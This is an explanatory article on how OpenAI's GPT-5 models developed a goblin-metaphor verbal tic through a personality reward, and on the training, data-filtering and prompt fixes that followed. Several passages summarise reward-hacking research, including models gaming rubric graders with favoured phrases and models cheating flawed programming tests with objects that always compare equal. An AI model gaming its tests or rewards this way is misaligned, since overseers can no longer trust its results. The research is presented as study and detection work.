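# OpenAI's fixes for the goblin habit: the Nerdy personality, the training changes and the Codex prompt ban

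## How GPT-5 models picked up the goblin habit

OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which power ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in unrelated answers, usually as a metaphor for something small and troublesome. The mentions became more and more frequent starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had used in training the "Nerdy" personality, one of ChatGPT's optional styles. By then it had withdrawn the personality, changed its training and added an instruction to Codex's prompt not to talk about goblins.

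Researchers call a habit like this a verbal tic. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define one as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", so a model that mentions goblins when someone asks about Dungeons & Dragons isn't showing a tic. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) lists raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words alongside goblins and gremlins, but excludes frogs because most mentions of them turned out to be legitimate.

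### Weights, prompts and two kinds of training

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. To write an answer, a computer uses the weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next word (strictly, fragment of a word), picks one, and repeats. Any tendency to write "goblin" where another writer would write "problem" is stored in the weights. Training changes the weights, but once a model is finished they stay the same, and everyone who uses that model gets the same ones.

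A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the user's message, normally out of the user's sight. The model reads it together with the question, and the instructions shift the probabilities for that conversation only. Take the prompt away and the old probabilities return, because the weights never moved. The Nerdy personality had a system prompt of its own, which told the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Codex has one too, a long standing text called its base instructions. (OpenAI's name for a prompt written by an application's builder is "developer prompt".)

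In reinforcement learning, the model answers practice questions and a scoring system grades each answer, or rollout. Each kind of score is called a reward signal. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, without separating the features that earned the score from those that happened to accompany them. If the scoring system gives playful answers higher scores, and those answers happen to contain goblins, training makes both playfulness and goblins more likely.

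Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Each example pairs a question with a finished answer, and training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce that answer, word by word. People can write the examples, but models can write them much more cheaply, and the examples then pick up the quirks of the model that wrote them. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a paper on how fine-tuned habits carry over between contexts, describes an experiment that did this deliberately. The researchers had a small open model answer 10,000 user messages from a public collection, under a prompt that began with the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and added an order to always include a goblin. They kept only the answers that included one. One of these responds to a question about the time in Perth with "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". A model trained on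 thousands of such answers will learn to bring up goblins, as the researchers intended, whereas goblins got into OpenAI's own fine-tuning data unintentionally.

### From GPT-5.1 to the Codex line

Nobody knows exactly when the habit began. OpenAI first saw it clearly after the launch of GPT-5.1 but says it may have started earlier. Ace Linguist (2026), a blogger on language, looked through old chats and found goblins and gremlins from the time of GPT-4o, an earlier model. One person's chat history can't show a trend, but it makes it plausible that training amplified a tendency the models already had. Ace Linguist had assumed the goblins were a deliberate imitation of humour on Tumblr, where users like to call themselves goblins.

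According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1 Model With New Personalization Options*, the Nerdy option already existed as "Nerd" before GPT-5.1, and OpenAI renamed it and added other styles in that release. In its launch announcement of 12 November, *GPT-5.1* (2025), OpenAI promised a warmer model that was easier to customise, but some users found it oddly overfamiliar. Their complaints led OpenAI to check for particular verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

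GPT-5.4 followed on 5 March 2026, and this time users noticed the word. A Hacker News post, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, reported three goblins in four messages, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast" and "hiding exclusions like little goblins". OpenAI saw the increase too, looked again and found that the mentions clustered among people who had chosen the Nerdy personality. An audit of its training then pointed to the reward meant to encourage that style. On 17 March the company announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) that it was withdrawing Nerdy "to simplify options and improve response quality", without mentioning goblins.

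The habit persisted in GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When OpenAI searched the new model's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Employees who tried the model in Codex noticed the habit immediately. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got a picture that The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes as looking more like a goblin. OpenAI added a line to Codex's base instructions to curb the habit. GPT-5.5 began to reach ChatGPT users on 23 April, according to OpenAI's release notes.

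Withdrawing the Nerdy personality in mid-March reduced mentions of goblins and other creatures in GPT-5.4's responses. The next model never had a Nerdy option in ChatGPT, but its creature mentions were higher than GPT-5.4's in OpenAI's running weekly average of ChatGPT and other live traffic.

The public learned of the Codex line on 28 April. Codex CLI, the command-line version of the agent, is open source, so anyone can read its instructions on GitHub. A user called arb8020 posted the passage on X, and Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted it the same day. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reproduces a post from that day in which Ethan Mollick reasoned that a company that keeps its prompts short would add such a line only if the model otherwise talked about goblins a lot.

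Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, denied it, and Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reports that he partly confirmed the real reason. He was replying to Barron Roth, a Google employee whose GPT-5.5 agents had used "goblin" several times in one day. Better evidence came from Arena, a site where people compare models, which has no anti-goblin instruction. Arena posted a chart of its own traffic showing that the creature words became more common over successive GPT models.

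Outsiders speculated about the cause for about a day before OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected guesses, including one from the blogger Scott Alexander. He suggested that a few of the people who rate answers for training liked goblins, and that the training process exaggerated their approval. He was right that training had exaggerated approval of goblins, but OpenAI blamed the Nerdy reward and didn't mention raters who liked goblins.

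### How one rewarded joke becomes a habit

OpenAI describes the mechanism as a five-step feedback loop. Suppose, for example, that during training under the Nerdy prompt, the model is asked why a web page keeps showing old prices. In one rollout, it recommends clearing the cache because the browser has saved an old copy of the page. In another, it gives the same advice but explains that "a small goblin in your browser is hoarding last week's page".

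1. The reward favours a playful style, so the goblin answer gets the higher score.
2. That score belongs to the whole answer. The advice, the joke and the word "goblin" all become somewhat more likely together, and the same thing happens with other high-scoring answers that contain the word.
3. In later rounds the model produces more goblins. There is one in the printer now, and another in a tax form.
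4. OpenAI reuses some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The browser answer is correct and pleasant to read, so it goes in, goblin included.
5. The model trains on the example as a model answer. It becomes more likely to write goblins, later rollouts contain more of them, and some of those can become examples in turn.

Step 4 matters because the reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt. If the saved examples include the question and answer but not that prompt, the model learns to mention goblins in ordinary replies. OpenAI has not described how it stored the examples, so this detail is a guess. The habit could also have spread without any reuse of rollouts, because all of ChatGPT's personalities run on the same weights, and training under one prompt can change the model's behavior under another.

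OpenAI measured the rate of goblin and gremlin mentions over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which is good evidence that the habit spread but weaker evidence of how it spread, since both routes would produce this result. The examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data show that step 4 could have contributed. Measuring how much would require training one model with those examples and another without them, and OpenAI reports no such experiment.

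### What a rise of 175% leaves out

A rise of 175% means that the word became 2.75 times as common. It does not say how common that was. If one answer in 100,000 contained "goblin" before GPT-5.1, the new figure is 2.75 in 100,000, and hardly any user would ever notice. If it was one in 100, the new figure is about one in 36, and a regular user would meet a goblin every few days. The missing number is the base rate, or what Wu and colleagues call response incidence:

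$$I = \frac{\text{responses that contain the word}}{\text{all responses}}$$

In its written account, OpenAI gives the ratio of the later figure to the earlier one, but neither figure. It also doesn't explain whether it counted answers or individual uses of the word, which would give different totals if one answer used the word three times. A change in answer length could also affect the ratio, because a longer answer has more room for any word.

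The 175% rise could also understate how much the tic grew, because the count includes mentions in replies to people who asked about goblins. Suppose that of every 100 mentions before the launch, 80 were legitimate and 20 were not. A 175% rise brings the total to 275. If legitimate use stayed at 80, the other 195 are unwarranted, nearly ten times as many as before. These proportions are made up, but if legitimate use stayed flat, unwarranted mentions grew by more than 175%.

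Users' reports can't fill the gap. The Hacker News writer estimated that the word appeared in over half of their conversations, but people who post about goblins presumably saw more of them than most users. The LessWrong post, by contrast, asked five GPT models ten times each what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and without a system prompt GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. GPT-5.2 used the word most in that test, in five of its ten answers.

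*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* gave these results too much weight as evidence against a training artefact. Zero in ten tries is compatible with a true rate as high as one in four. More importantly, the questions were short and self-contained, whereas the complaints were about metaphors in longer conversations and coding work. One reader replied that GPT-5.5 had produced goblins every other turn after being asked for a wry sense of humour and told that the goblins were welcome. A single base rate for all of ChatGPT would average over both kinds of use.

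### The measures and their dates

OpenAI had acted before it explained itself on 29 April, in one case six weeks before:

- Retirement of the Nerdy personality: 17 March 2026.
- Removal of the reward that favoured creature words: no published date; OpenAI reported it as done on 29 April.
- Filtering of creature words from the training data: likewise undated, and reported as done on 29 April.
- The line against creatures in Codex's base instructions: added after employees began testing GPT-5.5, and public knowledge by 28 April.
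- A command that starts Codex without that line: published with the explanation on 29 April.

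## Retiring the Nerdy personality

The earliest dated measure removed the Nerdy personality from ChatGPT's settings. Users can pick a personality under "Base style and tone", and the choice applies to all their chats, including existing ones, until they change it. OpenAI defines a personality as the style and tone of ChatGPT's replies. It doesn't change the model's capabilities or safety rules, and it isn't supposed to affect things the user asks ChatGPT to make. For example, someone who has picked Friendly and asks for Python code should get ordinary code. Saved memories and instructions typed into a chat can weaken or override a personality.

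Until March 2026 the personality menu had eight options, counting Default. Tom's Guide's *I changed ChatGPT's personality and it's 10x more useful now* recommended Nerdy for technical detail and enthusiastic explanations. The parts of Nerdy's system prompt that OpenAI has published also instructed the model to be passionate about truth, philosophy and the scientific method, to enjoy the strangeness of the world, and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

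Those parts don't mention goblins, but a model that has to explain tax law without sounding self-serious needs small jokes, and a goblin in the paperwork can be one of them. OpenAI thinks the prompt only partly explains the quirkiness, and attributes the rest to the reward it attached to the personality in training.

### The reason OpenAI gave

In its release note of 17 March, OpenAI said it was dropping Nerdy to simplify the options and improve responses. It also simplified the menus for choosing a model and retrying an answer that day, which fits the first reason. The second could cover the goblin habit, but only a reader who already knew about it would think so.

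OpenAI could have named goblins, as it had named other verbal habits. A day earlier, in a note on an update to another model, GPT-5.3 Instant, it had listed some of the teaser phrases it wanted to reduce, including "You'll never believe…".

Six weeks later, OpenAI published an account that listed the retirement first among its remedies, under the heading "The end of the goblins". It did not say outright that it retired Nerdy because of the goblins, but that is the natural reading, because OpenAI says it noticed the cluster among Nerdy users after launching GPT-5.4. If the goblins were the reason, it had at most twelve days, from 5 to 17 March, to spot the pattern and decide. But OpenAI has not dated the discovery, and *OpenAI's Goblins* (2026), a guide to ChatGPT's settings, says the company retired the option first and traced the cause over the following weeks. The guide gives no evidence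 for that order. Perhaps OpenAI knew by mid-March where the goblins were concentrated and only later learned which part of training had produced them.

### What users lost

OpenAI moved everyone who had chosen Nerdy to the default personality. The closest remaining option is Quirky, which OpenAI advertises as playful and full of creative metaphors, though it lacks Nerdy's emphasis on technical detail. Users could also recreate the old style by pasting the published part of the Nerdy prompt into ChatGPT's custom instructions, which apply to every chat. The limit is 1,500 characters, and the text fits easily. Anyone who did this while GPT-5.4 was available would probably have seen some goblin references return too, since the model itself had not changed.

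There is little sign that people missed Nerdy in particular. The protests on OpenAI's forum in *The New Models Feel Corporate* were about GPT-5.1, which the company had removed from ChatGPT on 11 March, six days before it dropped Nerdy. One poster called the personality of the newer models awful and begged for GPT-5.1 back; others felt talked down to. What they wanted was the manner of a whole model, which no setting on the menu could restore. (GPT-5.1 is also the model whose launch brought the 175% rise in "goblin", so at least some of its admirers must have put up with the creatures or liked them.)

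Creature jokes still appeared in the remaining personalities. OpenAI's help page listing them gives sample answers to the question of whether one could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket. In the Friendly answer, the best outcome is "a fuzzy chaos gremlin who enjoys smacking at balls for treats".

### Two thirds of the goblins

Retiring the Nerdy personality removed its prompt from ChatGPT, along with all the traffic that ran under it, but did not change the model's weights. The effect this could have on goblin mentions depends on how many came from Nerdy conversations. According to OpenAI, Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions in them.

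Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives the ratio between their rates:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest. If 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions of "goblin", Nerdy would have produced 2,500 of the responses and 200 of the mentions, or one mention for every 12.5 responses. The other 97,500 responses would share 100 mentions, or one for every 975. (The 300 is invented, but the ratio would be the same for any other number.)

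If OpenAI retires Nerdy and its former users get goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, their 2,500 responses will contain two or three instead of 200. The total will fall from 300 to about 103, a drop of about 66%.

This is a calculation, not something OpenAI measured. It assumes that former Nerdy users now see goblins at the ordinary rate, which is probably wrong, since they may well ask about fantasy games more than most people and some will have switched to Quirky. But the assumption hardly affects the result, because these users are such a small part of the traffic. If their rate stayed at ten times the ordinary one, the total would still drop by 58%, and if it fell to zero, the total would drop by 67%.

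The remaining hundred or so mentions are harder to get rid of. OpenAI charted how "goblin" mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under each personality, and PC Gamer's report on OpenAI's post gives the values. Mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under Default. They fell only under Professional and Efficient, with a 7% drop under Professional according to *OpenAI's Goblins*. Retiring Nerdy therefore did nothing about the increases under the other three personalities. A Nerdy user whom OpenAI moved to Default was still using a personality in which goblin mentions were 64% more common than two versions earlier.

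These percentages give a rough estimate of how much of the increase retiring Nerdy removed. A rise of 3,881% means nearly 40 times as many mentions, so the 200 from Nerdy would have been about 5 with GPT-5.2. If everything else rose as Default did, the other 100 would have been about 61. The same 100,000 responses would then have contained about 66 goblin mentions with GPT-5.2, 300 with GPT-5.4 and Nerdy, and 103 with GPT-5.4 without Nerdy. Most of the increase disappears, but goblins are still about one and a half times as common as with GPT-5.2. These figures are crude because they assume that Nerdy's share of the traffic stayed the same and that the 66.7% describes GPT-5.4. They also ignore the faster rises under Quirky and Friendly. Accounting for those would lower the GPT-5.2 figure and make the remaining increase larger.

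The same calculation suggests that Nerdy responses mentioned goblins only about three times as often as other responses under GPT-5.2, compared with 78 times as often later. If OpenAI didn't change the prompt's wording in between, the increase must have come from the model's training. Retiring the personality removed the prompt that brought out the trained habit most strongly.

During training, mentions rose at almost the same rate with and without the Nerdy prompt, but in ChatGPT "goblin" rose about 40-fold under Nerdy and less than doubled under Default. OpenAI doesn't reconcile the two results. They need not contradict each other, because one follows samples over the course of training and the other compares two finished models used by customers, who ask different things and choose their own settings. Still, the gap is a reason not to use the training result to predict what ordinary users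 would see.

### The drop on OpenAI's chart

OpenAI's chart of live traffic shows that mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of the model that reasons before it answers, fell after mid-March. OpenAI attributes the fall to the Nerdy personality's retirement, and a PC Gamer caption describes the mentions as plummeting. The drop was steep, which is consistent with the calculated 66%, but OpenAI's text gives no percentage that would allow a closer comparison.

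Even a closer match would prove less than it seemed to. The chart counts goblins and gremlins together, while the 66.7% is for "goblin" alone. If gremlins were spread more evenly across the personalities, the combined drop should be smaller. The chart line also covers a single model, whereas the 2.5% is Nerdy's share of all ChatGPT responses. People who chose a reasoning model may have been more likely to choose a personality as well, which would make the drop larger. And because each point is a one-week average, even an overnight change would look like a slope several days long.

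Two other changes happened at about the same time, but neither is likely to have caused the sharp drop in goblin mentions. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 on 11 March, it moved existing GPT-5.1 Thinking conversations to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the new model menu of 17 March may have changed who used that model and for what. OpenAI's explanation is much the simplest, because two thirds of the mentions came from one small group of conversations and that group's prompt disappeared.

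### A model that never had Nerdy

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy option, yet it has more goblins than GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's chart, so the habit must also have appeared under other prompts.

The size of this increase is unclear because OpenAI does not specify in its caption whether it compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 before or after the Nerdy personality was retired. If it used GPT-5.4 after the retirement, any rise in the ordinary rate would count as an increase. To exceed GPT-5.4 at its peak, with Nerdy users included, GPT-5.5 would have needed an ordinary rate almost three times as high, which in the example above means one mention for every 333 responses instead of one for every 975. In either case, the retirement had not ended the habit. Some of the increase could come from differences in what people used the two models for, since OpenAI does not say that it compared them on the same questions.

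Arena's chart, with its similar rise, is useful here because Arena's visitors met the models outside ChatGPT's menu of personalities.

A small test in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* had the opposite result. Each model was asked ten times, with no system prompt, for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.4 three times. GPT-5.5 never did, and answered "garden" nine times. This suggests the habit was fading by itself, but the test has the same weaknesses as the others in that post and can't outweigh two charts of real traffic.

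The guess in the post was that coding personas sometimes trigger the goblin habit. That would fit what OpenAI's employees saw in Codex, which has its own instructions and never depended on ChatGPT's personality menu. Removing the Nerdy personality from ChatGPT also did not change the rewards or examples used to train GPT-5.5.

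## Removing the reward that favoured creature words

Removing the reward behind the Nerdy option was a separate measure, because that reward acts during training, long before any user picks a personality.

### How a grader turns style into a number

A computer can check whether a program works by running it, but no such test settles whether an answer is playful enough. For qualities like this, developers often use a second language model, a grader, to score the answers. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, describe a common arrangement in which the grader goes through a list of yes-or-no criteria, known as a rubric. Each criterion has a weight $w_k$, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

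$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k h_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $h_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Developers can also score style and quality separately. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) trains models with one score for how closely a reply's approach matches a human adviser's and another for how good the reply is. OpenAI has not published its Nerdy grader or the weight it gave that grader's score, so the numbers that follow are invented.

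Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for a correct answer, 3 for a clear one and 2 for a playful one. Answers with and without a goblin do equally well on correctness and clarity, but 60% of the goblin answers earn the points for playfulness, compared with 50% of the others. If the total score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the goblin answers score 0.02 higher on average.

Nobody would notice that in a single score. But in a simplified model of training, each update multiplies the odds of a goblin by $e^{0.02}$, or about 1.02, and the increases compound:

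| Updates | Answers with a goblin, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 7 |
| 200 | 52 |
| 300 | 288 |
| 400 | 749 |

Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its starting point. A standard formula, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward Bias Substitution*, implies that the bonus and the penalty balance when the odds have grown by a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$, where $b$ is the bonus and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $b = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.005$, the goblins level off at 52 per 1,000, and halving $\beta$ raises that to 749.

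The playfulness bonus can have a disproportionate effect, because many training methods grade an answer against other answers to the same question. If all the answers are correct and clear, only their playfulness scores differ.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of habit. They trained a small open model with an ordinary grader and a second one that added 0.5 to the score whenever it found a favoured wording. For medical questions, the wording was "feel free". It appeared in 20% of the high-scoring answers at step 93 of training and 60% by step 111. A smaller bonus of 0.3 only delayed the rise, to 20% at step 139 and 60% at step 168. For instruction-following tasks, the favoured word was "empower". The model trained with that bonus scored 27.3 on a separate test of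 following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without it.

Their bonuses were far larger than the 0.02 in the example, and probably larger than any that goblin mentions received in OpenAI's training. But they also found that a habit took hold sooner if it already tended to accompany good answers early in training. Under a reward for playfulness, goblin metaphors did tend to accompany good answers, since they are usually part of a joke.

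### The comparison that pointed to the Nerdy reward

OpenAI began its audit by using Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. If the tasks had differed, a gap in scores might only have meant that fantasy stories are easier than tax questions. OpenAI then checked how its reward signals had scored the two groups. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

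OpenAI gives no formula for uplift, but the natural reading is a difference of mean scores within a dataset:

$$\text{uplift} = \bar r_{\text{with creature}} - \bar r_{\text{without creature}}$$

If the creature answers in a dataset average 0.72 and the rest average 0.70, the uplift is 0.02. The 76.2% is the share of datasets with an uplift above zero, so a dataset with an uplift of 0.001 counts as much as one with 0.2. In the other 23.8%, the creature answers scored the same or lower on average. Without knowing the typical uplift, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how quickly the reward should have spread creature words.

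OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets either, but it must be at least 21, since no smaller number can produce 76.2% (16 out of 21). If the reward didn't favour or penalise creature words, and each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of 21 results would be positive about 1.3% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though it would be more plausible if OpenAI checked dozens of reward signals and reported the most lopsided one. The finding is convincing because the signal belonged to the personality that produced two thirds of the goblin mentions in ChatGPT.

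The comparison can't show why the grader scored answers with goblins higher. Perhaps the word itself raised the score, or those answers were more playful in other ways too. A developer could find out by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" and scoring the otherwise unchanged answer again. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies the same principle by proposing explanations for a reward model's preferences and keeping the ones that survive tests on altered answers. OpenAI reports no such test. The cause makes little difference to how goblins spread, because training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer. It matters a good deal for the repair, because a grader that rewards whimsy in general will favour other whimsical language once the goblins are gone.

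### Tracking mentions with and without the prompt

The audit explained the goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt, the only place where OpenAI applied the reward. Its main evidence about mentions without that prompt is that they grew during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

Two rates can grow by the same proportion but by very different amounts. If mentions rose from 20 to 80 per 1,000 answers with the prompt and from 1 to 4 without it, both rates quadrupled, but the first rose by 60 and the second by 3. OpenAI's result is therefore compatible with goblin mentions remaining heavily concentrated among Nerdy users, as they were in ChatGPT.

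OpenAI concludes that the wider habit came from Nerdy training, and the parallel growth supports this. But the same growth would appear if another reward or set of examples were making goblins more common under every prompt. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and see whether goblins still became more common. It reports no such run, which would be expensive for a model of this size. The strongest evidence is that the reward favoured creature words and that these words became more common in both conditions while it was in use.

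### What removal leaves in place

OpenAI says it removed the "goblin-affine reward signal" from training. In the invented example, this sets the bonus of 0.02 to zero. If OpenAI did that after 300 updates, the model's rate would stop rising towards 749 goblins per 1,000 answers, but nothing would bring it back down from 288. The brake could even preserve the habit if the current round of training began with a model that already mentioned goblins often, because it holds the model close to that starting point.

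A model trained from the beginning without the reward should be much less affected, unless its training examples reintroduce the goblin habit. GPT-5.5 can't be used to test this because it started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the Nerdy reward on GPT-5.5, and its account gives no figures for how often a model trained entirely after the removal mentions goblins.

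Even a reward that discourages a habit may only suppress it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with a flawed set of tests as the reward. The models learned to cheat, for example by returning an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. A corrected reward suppressed the cheating, but it rapidly returned when the researchers brought back the flawed tests. The parallel is loose, because cheating on tests is a more elaborate behaviour than overusing a word. Still, it suggests that if OpenAI ever rewarded playfulness again in a model that had once learned the goblin habit, the habit might return quickly.

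### Repairing the grader instead

OpenAI could easily remove the reward because it had already given up the Nerdy personality. A company that wanted to keep a nerdy style would still need a reward for it, so it would have to correct the grader instead.

A more capable grader can reduce undeserved credit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on medical questions with a weak grader and with a strong one. When a grader credited an answer with newly satisfying a criterion, a panel of three stronger models checked that credit. The share of credits the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Even the strong grader could not make up for what the rubric left out. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of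 research on flawed graders, judges working without the rubric preferred the model from before training on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

A better grader would probably have done little to reduce the goblins, because scoring a single goblin joke as playful isn't a mistake. OpenAI itself calls one "little goblin" harmless and even charming. The problem was how often they appeared, which a grader can't detect when it scores one answer at a time. The fix would have to be in the rubric, perhaps as a criterion that denies credit for stock images, or in a comparison with the model's other recent answers.

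Developers can also retrain the grader to depend less on superficial features. This dependence is common. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark on which many reward models did barely better than chance at choosing the better answer when style gave no clue to it. *RewardExplainer* identified six suspect preferences in one reward model, including one for prestigious-sounding language, and used such findings to retrain three reward models. All three improved on tests of bias and kept most of their general ability.

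Some repairs keep the grader but change how its scores are combined. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random selection of criteria each time, so the model can't rely on any one. Xia and colleagues group the criteria by subject and give each group equal weight. Late in training on chat questions, their model averaged 72.5 on a test of answer quality, compared with 69.5 for the better version of Rubric Dropout and 67.4 with no repair. However, their problem was the opposite of OpenAI's. In their data, the model neglected communication style because other groups carried more weight. In the invented rubric above, equal weights would raise playfulness from a fifth of the reward to a third, and the bonus for goblins would grow with it.

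### Penalising the words

Only a penalty, of these options, would directly discourage a habit the model already has. For example, OpenAI could subtract 0.1 from the score of any answer containing one of the six creature words. But that would also penalise a correct answer about raccoons in the attic, so the penalty would need a grader that checks whether the creature is relevant to the question.

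The larger risk is that the model replaces one habit with another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small open model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter but also overconfident, and it did worse on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy didn't change, so the penalty must have caused the change. The reward model still gave credit for features that tend to accompany quality, and once long answers were penalized, sounding confident was an easier way to earn that credit. Similarly, a Nerdy model penalized for mentioning goblins could still earn reward for playfulness by mentioning kobolds.

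A related problem appears when developers penalise only the cases they can detect. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), models trained with such a penalty exploited the reward in ways the detector missed. As OpenAI investigated, its list of tic words grew from goblins and gremlins to include other creatures, which suggests that an early list would have been too short.

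Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biased rewards and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a substitution of this kind. They recommend retraining a model with the corrected reward, then measuring other habits in its answers as well as the targeted one. OpenAI would therefore need to count kobolds, and perhaps all whimsical metaphors. Removing the Nerdy reward carries less of this risk than adding a penalty, because it stops rewarding playfulness as well as goblins. A company that keeps the style would need a better rubric, or a method that confines a rewarded style to its own prompt, such as the one in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*.

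### OpenAI's audit tools

OpenAI ends its account by saying that the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour and fixing problems "at their root". It doesn't name or describe the tools, and doesn't appear to have published anything about them since. The comparison of rollouts with Codex is the only part of the method outsiders can see.

OpenAI's other publications on finding misbehaviour concern different methods. In January 2026, three months before the goblin account, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) described using reasoning models to find and diagnose unknown faults from users' responses. That approach would suit the goblin habit, which first came to light through complaints. In July, OpenAI and Apollo Research published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), which examines whether a model pursues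 reward as such, a different question from why one word became common.

The closest public equivalent to the goblin audit is Wang and colleagues' AI agent, which searches training records for habits like "feel free". It has access to the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. By comparing early answers with late ones, it identified the favoured wording and placed the start of the "feel free" habit at step 86, compared with step 91 in the researchers' own reference. It found all six of the habits they tested, for about five cents per training run. A simpler monitor that judged sampled answers one by one missed three of them, including "feel free".

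## Filtering creature words out of the training data

After OpenAI removed the Nerdy reward, responses no longer earned extra points for mentioning goblins. But OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that already mentioned them. A model can learn the habit from those examples without any reward.

Imitation pulls a model towards the rates in its examples. Suppose that 2% of the example answers about computer trouble contain a goblin, and that the model puts one in a share $p$ of its own answers. If we treat the goblin as a single yes-or-no choice, the error that training tries to reduce is

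$$L(p) = -0.02\log p - 0.98\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p = 0.02$. Training would therefore move a model towards mentioning goblins in 2% of answers, whether it started near zero or at 10%. If OpenAI removed 18 of every 20 goblin examples, the target would fall to about 0.2%. Unlike removing a reward, filtering can therefore weaken the habit in a model that already has it, but only on questions that resemble the examples.

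OpenAI also says the habit can spread through preference data. Each example pairs a better and a worse answer to the same question, and training makes the better one more likely. If the better answer mentions a goblin, training makes goblin mentions more likely too.

### Two descriptions of the filter

In its post of 29 April, OpenAI says it filtered training data "containing creature-words". That evening, Californian time, OpenAI (2026) summarised the post on X and described the filtered data differently, as data "where creatures appeared in irrelevant contexts".

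Taken literally, the post and the statement on X describe different filters. If a user asks how to run a fight against six goblins in Dungeons & Dragons, the answer can hardly avoid the word "goblin". The filter described in the post would remove that example, and the one described on X would keep it. Both would remove the answer about a goblin in the browser hoarding last week's page.

OpenAI hasn't published the filter, so outsiders can't check which description is accurate. The message on X is probably closer, because it is more specific and because the post describes the aim as making goblins less likely to "over-appear or show up in inappropriate contexts", which implies that some contexts are appropriate. But OpenAI could have had that aim and still used a crude filter, since one takes little work to build and the model had already learned from earlier training what a goblin is.

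The message also says that OpenAI removed the reward "for future models", but it's unclear whether the filtering was for future models too. OpenAI doesn't say whether it removed the creature examples from GPT-5.5's data in time to affect that model. Codex's prompt still needed a line about goblins for GPT-5.5, so either the filter came too late or it wasn't enough.

### How such a filter works

A filter for creature words has to match whole words and their plurals. Matching the letters anywhere they appear would wrongly flag many coding examples, because "progress" contains "ogre" and "controller" contains "troll".

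The next step is to decide whether the creature belongs in the answer. A language model can judge this by reading the question and answer together. This works better than keeping an example only if the user's question mentions the creature, a rule that would save the Dungeons & Dragons answer but delete a good answer to someone who hears scratching in the attic and hasn't thought of raccoons. Wu and colleagues warn that a high count alone doesn't make a word a tic, and recommend comparing the text with other writing for a similar purpose and audience. For example, the word "gremlin" rarely appears in printer repair guides but sometimes appears in database guides, because Gremlin is a query language.

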